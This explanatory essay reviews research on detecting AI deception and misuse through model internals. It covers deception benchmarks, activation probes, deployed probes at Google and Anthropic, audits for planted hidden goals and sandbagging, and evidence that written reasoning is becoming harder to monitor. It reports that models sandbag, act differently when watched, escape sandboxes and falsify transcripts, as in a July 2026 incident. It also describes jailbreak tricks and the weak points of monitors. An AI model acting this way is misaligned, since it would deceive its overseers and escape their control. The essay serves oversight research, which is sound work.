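A test of a lie detector depends on accurate labels, but it is difficult to establish that a model is lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares the problem to interpreting a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe that it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned a reflex without intending to make Alice believe anything, in which case a detector for strategic deception could be correct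 not to flag its answers.

Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model's false statement is deceptive. MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, includes a prompt in which the model is a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility and has a chance to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When Smith's team asked the model who would be most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. MASK would count the Secret Service answer as dishonest, although an actor who says false lines isn't deceiving the audience.

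A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith's team told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini kept identifying itself as Qwen and was very hard to convince otherwise. If the prompt really changed Gemini's belief about which model it was, these statements were honest mistakes.

These problems affect Liars' Bench, a collection of tests on which detectors often do little better than chance, according to Cooney and colleagues. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes one test in which the model has to convince the user of something untrue about itself, such as that it is human. In another, someone with harmful aims asks the model a multiple-choice question about biology or computer security, and a wrong answer counts as a lie if the model had shown that it knew the right one. But with an earlier version of that test, Smith's team found that the model Gemma often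 chose a wrong answer and immediately explained that it had done so on purpose. That looks more like a clumsy refusal than an attempt to deceive. Detectors may therefore score poorly on the benchmark partly because some answers are wrongly labelled as lies.

FIBS labels knowing falsehoods instead of deception, so its labellers do not have to establish what the model intends, but they still have to establish what it believes. Labels based on the model's written reasoning are more convincing, since some models state outright that they plan to deceive. But this method labels every deception that the model does not write about as honest, and a detector trained on these labels might learn to recognise only the wording of such plans.

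Cooney and colleagues point out that the difficulty is partly circular. To prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers need some way to detect the lie, so their tests contain only lies that can be detected somehow. Hollinsworth's team had a related problem with the organism that did badly at mathematics. They concluded that the probe was probably right and that the model didn't believe it had the hidden goal when asked. They had some independent evidence, because the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Still, if researchers may question the label whenever a probe fails, it is hard for any test to count against the probe.

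### The original computation or a second reading

A successful probe may detect what the model was computing when it acted, or it may just use information the model extracted from the conversation's text. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities by training monitors on activations from a second reading of the conversation.

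In their main experiment, the researchers gave a model posts by people asking whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, along with a hint about which answer the user preferred. The monitor, a small set of extra weights active only after the conversation ended, had to detect whether the hint had changed the model's answer. It could use everything the model had computed up to then. To confirm that the monitor could detect something absent from the text, the researchers added either a random vector or its negative to an activation, and the monitor learned to distinguish the two.

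They then trained separate monitors on altered versions of each conversation, still predicting what had happened in the original. One version paraphrased the post, another kept every word but put the whole conversation into a single message, and a third added a note that the conversation was a replay. For Qwen3-14B, the AUROC was 0.96 with the original activations, 0.95 with each of the two versions that kept the wording, and 0.88 with the paraphrase. Across all the models and tasks, the original activations gave a higher AUROC than the best alternative, but never by more than 0.014.

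Most of the monitor's success therefore doesn't depend on having the original computation. The text alone may still not be enough, because every version passed through the same model. When that model processes a dispute again, it may produce the same judgment as before. The monitor can use that judgment, which an outside reader might not share, to assess whether the hint mattered.

The original activations helped more on posts where paraphrasing changed the model's unprompted answer, and therefore the correct label. A simple baseline that uses only how strongly the model preferred its answer did well overall, but its AUROC was up to 0.275 lower on these posts than on the rest. Access to the original computation may therefore be most valuable when behaviour is hard to predict from the content of a request. The experiment covered only single-token answers with two options, so the advantage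 could be larger or smaller for long plans.

### Concepts that occur together

A probe can also fail because its training examples mix the concept with something else. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this on about 383,000 artificial sentences, each with a known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They gradually increased the correlation between pairs of concepts, such as positive sentiment and science. Probes tolerated correlations up to about 0.5, and most methods got worse beyond that. For two yes-or-no concepts that are each present half the time, a correlation of 0.5 means that both are present or both are absent in 75% of the examples. In principle, a few examples with only one of the two concepts are enough to separate them, but in practice most methods needed many more.

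Deception data could easily exceed this level, since lies in experiments usually follow an instruction or pressure to lie. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.000, and that probes also transferred between model families. The prompts that produced lies were longer than the honest ones, so the researchers repeated the language test with padding to equalise the lengths. But padding doesn't remove the difference in content. A probe that detected an instruction to lie could also score perfectly in every language, yet be useless against a model that lies without being told to. Varying the training data, as in FIBS, is a sensible remedy, although researchers can't be sure they have varied everything that matters.

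Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which try to give each concept its own features, did not solve this problem in tests by Mueller and colleagues. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over ten or more features. Steering with a single feature usually changed several concepts. An overseer who turned down a "deception" feature could therefore also change the tone or subject of the model's writing.

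### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE features make better detectors than raw activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the yes and no examples and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these detectors with five standard methods that used the activations directly.

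The researchers chose the best method for each task on one set of examples and tested it on another, to avoid picking winners after the fact. They chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average result. They expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, so they also tried small training sets, unequal groups and wrong labels, but found no consistent gain in any of them.

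On eight tasks with altered test data, such as sentences in another language, SAE probes often did worse than plain logistic regression. Dropping features that looked irrelevant raised the AUROC slightly on two of the tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, but worsened performance on a third. Irrelevant features therefore explain only part of the SAE probes' poor performance.

An automatic label does not guarantee that a feature will work either. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), features labelled as deception failed to prevent models from lying strategically in a game, though SAEs revealed some clear patterns in responses to insider-trading prompts. Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods such as probes when researchers already know which concept they want. SAEs could still serve their original purpose of suggesting concepts nobody thought to look for, but neither study tested this.

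### A handful of real examples

Real deception by a capable model would be better training data than staged lies, but an overseer might have only a few confirmed cases. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested how well probes trained on one to ten positive examples detect spam emails and dishonest answers in MASK.

Harmless (negative) examples are plentiful, so researchers compared training probes on equal numbers of positive and negative examples with training them on a few positives and many negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). The extra negatives raised the AUROC of the best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty, but made almost no difference when there were 50 or more positives. They also didn't clearly help a spam detector trained on emails to recognise spam in text messages. Its AUROC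 on text messages rose by 0.012, but the share of spam it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 3 percentage points.

Adding spam examples written by a language model helped the probes about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the generated text. Probes also tended to need fewer positive examples on larger models.

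These results are encouraging for an overseer who catches a model deceiving someone once or twice. But spam is an easy concept for a language model, and the MASK answers may be role-play. Tyagi and Heimersheim also point out that an advanced model might be the only system able to write convincing new examples of its own deception, and nobody could easily check the examples' quality.

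## Audits and deployed monitors: what concepts have contributed in practice

Developers can use a model's internal concepts to catch misuse they already know how to describe, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. They might also use them to discover an aim nobody has thought of, such as a loyalty that the model picked up in training and doesn't reveal. Google and Anthropic have both run probes for known misuse on live traffic. Most of the evidence on hidden aims comes from exercises in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another team looks for it.

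### Google's probes for Gemini

The public version of Gemini, Google's language model, includes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains how Google DeepMind developed them on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because they look a lot like requests from ordinary security work. Asking for instructions on breaking into a database counts as harmful, while asking how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 doesn't.

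The probes also had to work on much longer inputs than those they were trained on. The attacks used for training had fewer than 10,000 tokens, but Gemini accepts about a million. The team built test inputs, typically around 900,000 tokens long, by surrounding a short request with code from public repositories.

A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss a short attack in a long input, because the other tokens lower the average. If an attack consists of 50 tokens that score 10 each and all other tokens score 0, the average is 10 for the attack alone but only about 0.0006 for a 900,000-token input containing it. Such probes missed 99% of attacks in long inputs.

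An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but this helps less as inputs get longer. If 50 tokens each have 150 times the weight of an ordinary token, they make up 89% of the total weight in a 1,000-token input but only 0.8% in a 900,000-token input. The attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks.

Using only the highest-scoring token solves the dilution problem, but gives long inputs more chances to cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, an input of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. The team chose a compromise that takes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages, so one odd token is less likely to trigger it.

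The table shows some of the error rates, in per cent, that Kramár and colleagues measured. The last column covers attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long inputs | Known jailbreaks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1 | 0.5 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
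| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 44.8 |
| Ten-token windows (selected) | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1 | 0.7 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

Training an attention probe directly on long inputs also worked, but took 22 times as much compute. The team trained each design from 100 seeds and kept the probe that did best on separate validation data. Choosing a better design reduced the error about 13 times as much as choosing a better seed. An automated search, in which a language model wrote and revised the code, tried about 2,500 designs and found one based on maximum scores, similar to the team's own.

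The team ranked the detectors by a single score that combined nine error rates. The stated formula weights false alarms on ordinary traffic by 50, missed attacks by 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions by 2. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04% and the selected probe 2.64%. However, these totals match the individual error rates only if missed attacks are weighted by 2. With the stated weight of 5, Flash would score about 3.1% and the probe about 4.2%. The paper also states that one of the probes outperforms every language model, but in its results that probe scored 2.50%, worse than both Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

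The probe's main advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model, which makes a strong case for combining the two. The combined system uses the probe's verdict when its score is clearly high or clearly low, and passes everything in between to the language model. Passing on about 8% of requests gave a lower error than either detector alone, and a combination that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash did slightly better than Flash. The error bars are wide, and the team chose the best settings using the test data, which slightly inflates the combination's measured performance. But even if it only equalled Flash, the saving would be worthwhile.

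On short, ordinary coding requests, the selected probe had a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, or about 7,000 alarms per million requests. Like the probe for high-stakes requests, it therefore works better as a first filter than as a way to block users. It also doesn't stop a determined attacker, since it missed over 40% of the disguised attacks. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. All these figures come from test sets, so they don't show how many real attacks the deployed probes have caught.

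### Probes in Anthropic's misuse classifiers

Anthropic uses probes to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are part of a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving answers it would normally refuse to give. Its earlier system used one language model to check the user's request and another to check the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around that system. Attackers could scatter a harmful question through computer code and have the model reassemble it, or have the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals. The new system reads each answer together with the request, which makes both tricks easier to spot.

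It also has a linear probe, which reads the activations of all the layers while the model writes its answer. Each conversation has a single label, even if it becomes harmful only halfway through, so ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving the harmless opening a low score. Anthropic therefore weights each token's error by the exponential of its score. A token that scores 2 has about 1,100 times the weight of one that scores −5, so low scores on the opening are barely penalised. Anthropic also averages the scores over 16 tokens during training, which keeps a single odd word from raising an alarm.

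Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks to test whether the probe makes different mistakes from a text monitor. Scores from the probe and a small language-model classifier were less correlated than scores from two such classifiers. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, although the probe takes almost no compute to run. This is some of the best evidence that activations can add to what a text monitor provides.

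In December 2025, Anthropic tried the full system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting its decisions affect users. The probe passed 5.5% of the traffic to a language model, which combined its own score with the probe's. The system would have refused 0.05% of requests, slightly more than the 0.036% refused by a two-stage system without a probe. It used about a fortieth of the computation of a single language-model classifier that reads everything, but much of that saving came from other improvements. The two-stage system without a probe already used considerably less computation than the single classifier, and adding the probe reduced it by a further factor of eight.

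Anthropic paid people to attack the system. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, compared with five in 569,000 attempts against the version without a probe. Cunningham and colleagues call the new system the most robust they tested, but these numbers are too small to establish this. If both versions were equally vulnerable, 198,000 attempts would turn up no more than one serious vulnerability about half the time. No attacker found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. Attackers in the programme hadn't found such a method for the version without a probe either, but outside experts later found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

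The refusal rate measures how often the system would intervene, but not how many of those refusals were correct or how many harmful answers got through. The probe is also limited by its labels, which came from another classifier trained from a written description of forbidden weapons topics. A probe trained this way may recognise a forbidden request that is disguised in an unfamiliar way, but its training gives it no basis for detecting a danger that isn't in the description.

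### Looking for a planted flaw

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind audit, in which investigators had to find an objective that the organisers had trained into a model. Later exercises adopted several of its methods. One is to have the model write the user's next message, because a model that has learned to hide something in the assistant's messages may reveal it in the user's.

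Because a single model can't show which tools work in general, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. They trained half of the models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and half on fictional documents that described it. They then trained all 56 models not to confess, using a milder method for half of each group and a stronger one for the rest.

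The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in each experiment it had one additional tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. Each model was audited 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
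| Many varied text completions | 58.0% |
| Many varied messages written as the user | 53.2% |
| Many varied answers with a prescribed opening | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, another language model wrote a wide range of prompts, and the auditor read the audited model's outputs. None of these tools uses the network's internals. When the auditor had to write such prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, so most of the gain came from the variety of prompts.

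Tools that read or change activations helped only with the models that were easier to audit. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, while text completion reached 86.6%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group of models. On models with the stronger training against confession, tools that had helped elsewhere often made the auditor perform worse.

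This result is discouraging for internal methods, but it depends on who used them and how. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence that the auditor failed to use, because it rarely called the tool, couldn't tell the useful evidence from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a guess. A human expert might do better. The sparse autoencoder tool also showed only the features that were active on 50 general prompts. A feature for a secret loyalty that matters only in conversations about foreign policy may not have been active on any of them, and a different autoencoder might have had a clearer feature for it.

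### Models that hide their abilities

The auditors in AuditBench knew that every model had a hidden behavior. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the task more realistic by including models that did not sandbag. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model believing it to be harmless. One team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

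A second team had 160 working hours to find which of five models were sandbagging by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using deception probes. It identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly flagged the three that were not sandbagging. It therefore classified one model correctly, whereas labelling all five as not sandbagging would have classified three correctly.

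The probes did better than the investigators. On one sandbagging model, the probes indicated deception in many of the tests, while the transcripts showed little evidence of it because the model had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers. But the probes also gave false alarms on harmless habits such as double negatives. The investigators had no reliable way to distinguish these from signs of deception and found the readings hard to calibrate and explain, so they couldn't tell that they should trust the probes.

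In a second phase, the team had 80 hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct example of how to answer a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers on that kind of test. This let the team find the sandbagger it had missed, but it still got only two out of five right, because the training also sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training as a precaution, since a developer can remove sandbagging without knowing whether there was any. The method doesn't depend on finding a concept in the network, but it worked only with examples from the test in question.

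These results come from one team of investigators and a few models, so they don't establish a reliable success rate for any method. Models trained to respond to a password may also be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms without having been trained to. After the game, the researchers got promising results from sparse autoencoders and from probes built specifically to detect sandbagging, but by then they knew which models were sandbagging.

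Jordan Taylor, who led the study, wrote in a personal comment in 2026 that auditors can usually find a hidden goal today if developers planted it and the model is aware of it. Taylor's two examples of how to find one were white-box techniques, which use the model's internals, and prefilling, where the auditor writes the start of the model's answer. Prefilling needs no access to activations, and AuditBench supports it better than it supports white-box techniques. A goal that arises by accident in training may be harder to find than a planted one, because nobody knows it exists and the model may not be able to describe it.

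### Suppressing the idea of a test

An audit can also fail because the model recognises that it is being tested. In AISI's tests, models sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether anyone was monitoring them, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Developers can try to address this by finding a direction in the model's activations that represents "this is a test", subtracting it and repeating the audit. If the model then behaves worse, its good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test.

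Anthropic used this approach on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In the system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model, the company reported that some kinds of misbehaviour became more common when it suppressed such directions. Unlike in detection, the researchers change a concept they have already chosen in order to make an ordinary behavioural test more informative about things they haven't thought of.

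The results need the same controls as any other intervention. Suppose a model sabotages its task in 1% of tests, and in 5% after the edit. If random edits of the same size also produce 5%, the edit may only have disrupted the good behavior the model learned in training. If they produce 1%, the direction matters, but it might represent "this story is fictional" rather than "someone is testing me". An unchanged rate doesn't prove that the model behaves well outside tests, because the model may also represent the test in a way the edit didn't affect. In AuditBench, steering the audited models towards "honesty" lowered the auditor's success rate by 13 percentage points, which is a reason not to rely on a direction's name.

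Outsiders can't settle these questions by repeating the experiment, because the weights of such models aren't public, so they have to rely on the company's choice of direction, strength and scenarios. A system card can therefore show that a developer looked for this problem and found some sign of it, but a reassuring result is much harder for outsiders to evaluate.

### When written reasoning becomes less informative

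In practice, overseers rely mainly on text. Current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers have other models read it for signs of trouble. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

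One reason is that models need to write less. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, solved, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models tested before it, the limit was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions, so the results don't show how often models leave things out in normal use.

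AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The rise is still worrying because it shows how much an overseer could miss if written reasoning stopped being informative and only actions were left to monitor.

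OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue. They found that better pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, helps models reason without writing out the steps, and that later stages can make models better at controlling what they write. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) mentions activations as another possible source of evidence, but the company's safety arguments have so far relied partly on written reasoning.

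AISI doesn't think other methods can fully replace text monitoring yet. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) calls methods that use a model's internals a promising but immature backstop, with simple probes only starting to come into use. This fits the evidence from Google and Anthropic. Their probes work because people can label thousands of examples of a forbidden request, but no comparable set of labelled plans exists. The probes that competed with text monitors in simulated sabotage are the closest thing to a replacement, but most of the agents in those tests were following an instruction to sabotage. Barez and colleagues also think it unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch the failures that behavioural tests miss.

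An incident in July 2026 shows how far practice is from using activations in this way. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR and the research organisation Redwood Research investigated. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post about the case, points out that the investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, and that METR's 91-page report never mentions activations or interpretability. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and METR found small successful edits in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Even so, monitoring the agents' written reasoning might have been enough to prevent the break-in. OpenAI said that its reasoning monitor, which wasn't running at the time, would have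 alerted its security team more than a day earlier.

Investigators can sometimes use a probe after such an incident without the original activations. Oldfield and colleagues found that monitors did almost as well when the same model reread the conversation, though a falsified transcript could mislead them. In this case METR couldn't do that, because the main model involved was no longer available to query. A developer that wants to examine a model's concepts after an incident has to keep the model, or at least record its activations while it runs.
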